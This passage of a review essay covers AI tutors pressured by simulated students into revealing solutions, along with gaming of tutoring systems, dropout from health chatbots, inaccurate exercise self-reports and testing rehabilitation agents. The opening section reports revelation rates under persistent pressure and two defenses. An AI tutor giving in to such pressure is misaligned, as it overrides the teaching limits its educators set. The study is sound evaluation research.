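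When the researchers wrote the student's prompts in advance, the most effective of six kinds of pressure got the tutor to give the answer in 74% of conversations, averaged across the tutors, and the least effective did so in 47%. Having a language model improvise the student's part worked much less well because the model was too cooperative. In 61% to 75% of conversations, it followed the hints and solved the problem itself instead of pressing the tutor. Simulated customers have a similar weakness.

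Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a student model on examples of persistent pressure. They also tried two defenses. In one, a checker looks for the solution in each tutor reply, and another model rewrites the reply if necessary. In the other, the tutor must reason about how to teach the student before answering. The table shows how often each tutor revealed the solution.

| Tutor model | Improvising student | Trained student | Trained student, replies checked | Trained student, tutor reasons first |
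|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 34% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4% | 70% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 82% | 61% | 38% |

A developer who tested Qwen2.5-32B only with the improvising student would have thought it nearly safe. Training models to teach didn't help much. Three models built as tutors gave the trained student the answer in 70% to 83% of conversations. Both defenses worked well for two of the three models in the table, but the weakest model still revealed many answers. Reasoning first also helped outside mathematics, cutting the rate from 88% to 10% on multiple-choice questions and from 88% to 41% on programming tasks.

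GPT-5 withheld answers far more reliably than the open models, though some of its hints nearly revealed the answer. Current models may well do even better.

These rates measure only whether the tutor revealed the solution, so a tutor that never said anything useful would get a perfect score. Zhao and colleagues left the quality of the hints to later work. Withholding the solution also doesn't guarantee that students learn, because a student who wants the answer to a homework question can paste it into a different chatbot.

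### Are the students at fault?

Calling these students uncooperative reflects the teacher's point of view. A student with four assignments due tomorrow has good reason to finish each one quickly, and Kobler and colleagues accept that seeking answers may be a rational response to such pressure. On this view, the fault lies with programs that reward finishing rather than understanding.

*Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of what explains gaming. In that study, software features such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints explained up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as student traits such as interest in mathematics.

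Zhang and colleagues' own study suggests that gaming the system takes effort. Ten university students talked aloud while they solved chemistry problems with a tutoring program. The researchers divided the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each and found gaming in 39. Students said an average of 105 words in clips with gaming and 74 in the others. While gaming, they were also more likely to be working through information from the program, and apparently less likely to be planning their next step. The researchers conclude that students who game the system are thinking, but in a reactive way that doesn't help them learn.

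I find this only partly convincing. Reading a hint aloud counted as working through information, and frequent use of hints was one of the signs of gaming, so some of the difference follows from the definitions. I also doubt the strength of the finding about planning, because it is based on about 21 clips without gaming and eight with it. The paper's confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.55 for the odds ratio is far too narrow for so little data.

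Changing a tutor's design can reduce this behavior. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) tested a logic tutor that predicted when students would need help and offered them partly worked steps unprompted. Students who used it made fewer very quick hint requests than a control group. They had less reason to ask, but partly worked steps are also harder to exploit than a bottom-out hint because they leave some of the work to the student.

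The objection is therefore a good guide to what developers should fix, but it doesn't make the program's estimates accurate, because a student who copies an answer for a good reason still leaves a record that overstates what they know.

Silence is just as hard to interpret. In *TutorUp*, Pan, Schmucker and colleagues (2025) asked 102 volunteer tutors on a Mexican online platform about disengaged students. Besides lack of interest, the tutors described students who were tired, afraid of making mistakes, behind, or bored because they had finished early. Some knew the answer but didn't say it. A program that treated silence as ignorance would underestimate these students, and treating it as unwillingness would be unfair to those who were afraid.

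### Rehabilitation agents

Patients recovering from an injury or a stroke often have to exercise at home for months without a therapist. A conversational agent can remind them, ask how a session went and adjust the plan. *Towards RehabCoach* (Devittori, Akeddar and colleagues, 2024) describes one such agent, RehabCoach, an app for people who have had a stroke. Each morning it asks when the patient wants to train. It sends a reminder at that time, asks about the session afterwards and sums up the day in the evening. Patients mostly answer by pressing buttons.

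Four patients and five health professionals tried the app, each in a single session of about 45 minutes. The patients completed more than 93% of their tasks. This shows that some people can use such an app after a stroke, but it is almost no evidence about unwilling users, because a researcher sat with each participant, nobody used the app at home, and the study excluded people with major problems of memory, comprehension or communication.

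Small errors by patients can easily cause a log to be misread. One patient sent an empty message instead of typing an answer. Another was supposed to change the suggested training time from 2 p.m. to 3 p.m. but accepted 2 p.m. In a real deployment, the empty message would look like a refusal to answer. The other patient would appear to have agreed to 2 p.m. and might then seem to have skipped a session.

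Sicilia and colleagues gave rehabilitation as one setting where uncooperative users could do harm, but their experiment used a guessing game. Nobody seems to have measured how often patients deliberately mislead, ignore or insult a rehabilitation agent, or how this affects their recovery. The closest evidence comes from studies of dropout and of how accurately people report their exercise.

### Patients who drop out

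Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, combined 41 randomized trials of mental health chatbots and found that, on average, 21.8% of people who received a chatbot dropped out. The rate was 18% in studies of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. Dropout was higher when the chatbot worked without any human support. Rates varied so much between trials that the average is a poor prediction for any particular chatbot.

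Jabir and colleagues counted people as dropouts if they did not complete the final assessment, whether or not they had stopped using the chatbot. The difference between dropout and non-use can be large. In *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, only 327 of the 858 teenagers assigned a chatbot ever opened it.

Figures for stroke rehabilitation are similar on average and vary at least as much, although most of these programs use devices or human therapists rather than chatbots. In *START*, a Swiss program that combined home exercise with remote coaching, 11 of 40 patients (27.5%) dropped out. *Telerehabilitation and Its Impact Following Stroke* cites a review in which 13 of 248 patients (5.2%) did. Chatbots can also keep people involved. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports 92% adherence to a workplace chatbot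 for neck, shoulder and back pain.

Dropout biases an agent's data when the people who leave differ from those who stay. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, the dropouts had started with worse depression and anxiety. A developer who looked only at the remaining users would think the chatbot's users were healthier than they were, and might tune it for people with mild symptoms. But developers can't apply a standard correction, because the pattern varies between studies. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* found that age predicted who finished and symptom severity did not, and Jabir and colleagues found no trait that reliably predicted dropout.

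### Reported and measured exercise

Patients who stay in treatment often overstate how much of it they have done. In *Nonsurgical management of hallux valgus*, a trial of treatments for bunions, 57% of patients had worn their shoes and insoles for long enough according to their diaries, but only 14% according to a temperature sensor. For exercise, the figures were 43% in the diaries and 7% in an app.

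A small study, *A Portable System for Remote Rehabilitation Following a Total Knee Replacement*, found a similar gap over ten weeks of exercise. Six of the ten people with an exercise device said they had done more than 90% of their exercises, but the device's records put average use at 37%. In the control group, five of nine people also said they had done more than 90%, but the paper logs the group kept during those weeks showed an average of 50%.

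Patients can give inaccurate answers without lying. Someone asked about the past week may remember the good days, or give the answer they think a therapist wants. *Use of a Single-Item Ecological Momentary Assessment to Measure Daily Exercise* compared 79 adults' answers to a daily question about exercise with data from motion sensors over 12,807 days. The totals were fairly close, as participants reported exercise on 37.5% of days and the sensors recorded it on 32.2%, but agreement about individual days was weak (kappa = 0.36).

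*Accuracy in the Estimation of Self-Reported Knee Brace Wear Time* likewise found that people's daily reports of how long they had worn a brace were inaccurate, although averages over the whole study agreed very well with sensor readings. An agent that changes the plan every day therefore relies on inaccurate reports. One that waits for a week or two of reports would make fewer mistakes but be slower to notice a real problem.

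Sensors and app records can also miss exercise. In *Older adults' preferences for, adherence to and experiences of two self-management falls prevention home exercise programmes*, some people exercised regularly without recording it, and others stopped opening the app once they knew the exercises by heart. The 7% figure from the bunion trial may be too low for the same reason. *Smartphone Apps to Support Falls Rehabilitation Exercise* notes that a phone's sensors can't adequately detect strength and balance exercises that people do standing still. In *Adherence to unsupervised exercise in sedentary individuals*, fewer than half the people in one group wore their heart-rate monitors regularly.

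### What the agent then recommends

Suppose a program prescribes ten leg raises a day and makes the exercise harder after any week in which the patient averages at least eight. The man with the healing knee does all ten on three good days and reports them. On the other four days his knee hurts, so he does none and doesn't open the app.

If the program averages only the three reports it has, it gets ten a day and makes the exercise harder for a man whose knee hurts most of the week. If it counts the four missing reports as zero, it gets 30/7, or about 4.3 a day. That average is correct if he skipped the exercise on those four days, but the program might respond by sending more reminders, which won't help with the pain. If he exercised every day and just didn't open the app, the second method would be wrong, but the log would be the same.

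False reports can bring on harder exercises too soon, and they can also make a useful exercise look ineffective. If the man does four leg raises a day, reports nine and fails to improve, his therapist may conclude that the exercise doesn't work, although he never really tried it. An agent trained on data from many such patients could then stop recommending the exercise to others who would benefit from it.

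The program could reduce these errors by treating a missing report as unknown and asking about it before changing anything. It could also require independent evidence, such as a short test of strength or movement, before making an exercise harder. When the evidence conflicts, it is usually safer to keep the plan as it is and tell the therapist, because an exercise that is too hard can cause an injury, while one that is too easy wastes time.

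### Pain, fatigue and impaired speech

Many patients who seem unwilling are unable to do what the agent asks. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* lists fatigue, uncomfortable devices and unfamiliar technology among the reasons people drop out. In *Feasibility of ROBUST*, three of nine stroke patients did not reach their home training target, which they blamed on the combination of housework, therapy sessions and other medical care.

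Impaired speech is particularly easy to mistake for disengagement. A stroke can cause aphasia, which makes it hard to find words or understand them. Someone with aphasia may reply slowly, in single words or with the wrong word. A detector that looks for short, late or irrelevant answers would probably classify this person as uninterested. Speech recognition may add errors if the person's pronunciation has changed.

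RehabCoach handles silence fairly sensibly. If a patient doesn't reply within ten minutes, it marks the conversation as incomplete and moves on to the next, without recording a reason. Ten minutes may be too short for someone who is resting or can't easily pick up a phone. Buttons make replying easier, but two of the professionals and one of the patients wanted more options, especially where the choices were opposites. A patient who managed half of an exercise and can answer only "yes" or "no" has to misreport it. Buttons for "too painful", "too tired" and "no time" would give the agent much better information.

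Methods for dealing with abusive users could harm patients. *LETGAMES* (2026) presents an AI system that turns cognitive training into games for people with cognitive impairment. It lists risky behaviors from safety guidelines, including blaming patients, threatening them to gain cooperation, arguing when they don't comply, ignoring them, and repeating the same words when they can't follow. A chatbot that warned a confused patient and then ended the conversation would do at least two of these.

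### Simulated patients who resist

Developers could test for such mistakes with simulated patients before release, and researchers have begun to build them for other kinds of care. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) uses a simulated counseling client who resists the counselor to test four models built for psychological support and four general ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers counted how often each model's interventions provoked resistance, and human judges rated how well the model responded and whether the client made progress afterwards. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) simulates patients with cognitive impairment in conversations with human and AI therapists, but mainly to test how realistic the patients are.

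Most other simulated patients are built to train people. For example, *Designing VR Simulation System for Clinical Communication Training* (2025) describes a simulated patient with lung disease who refuses to attend therapy because he sees no point in it. Human clinicians practice with him, but the same script could in principle test an AI coach.

It is hard to make a language model play a resistant patient convincingly. Counselors who used the system in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) found its simulated patients too motivated and agreeable, and wanted them to be more ambivalent. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), the simulated patients did resist advice, but one participant said that most real people just lie.

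Rehabilitation agents need to be tested on whether they can distinguish disengagement from physical difficulty, but no such test seems to exist. It would need at least two simulated patients who leave similar logs: one who skips the exercises and claims to have done them, and one who tries but is in too much pain to finish. The simulator would also have to track how the patient's body responds, so that researchers could check whether the agent's next recommendation would have been safe.
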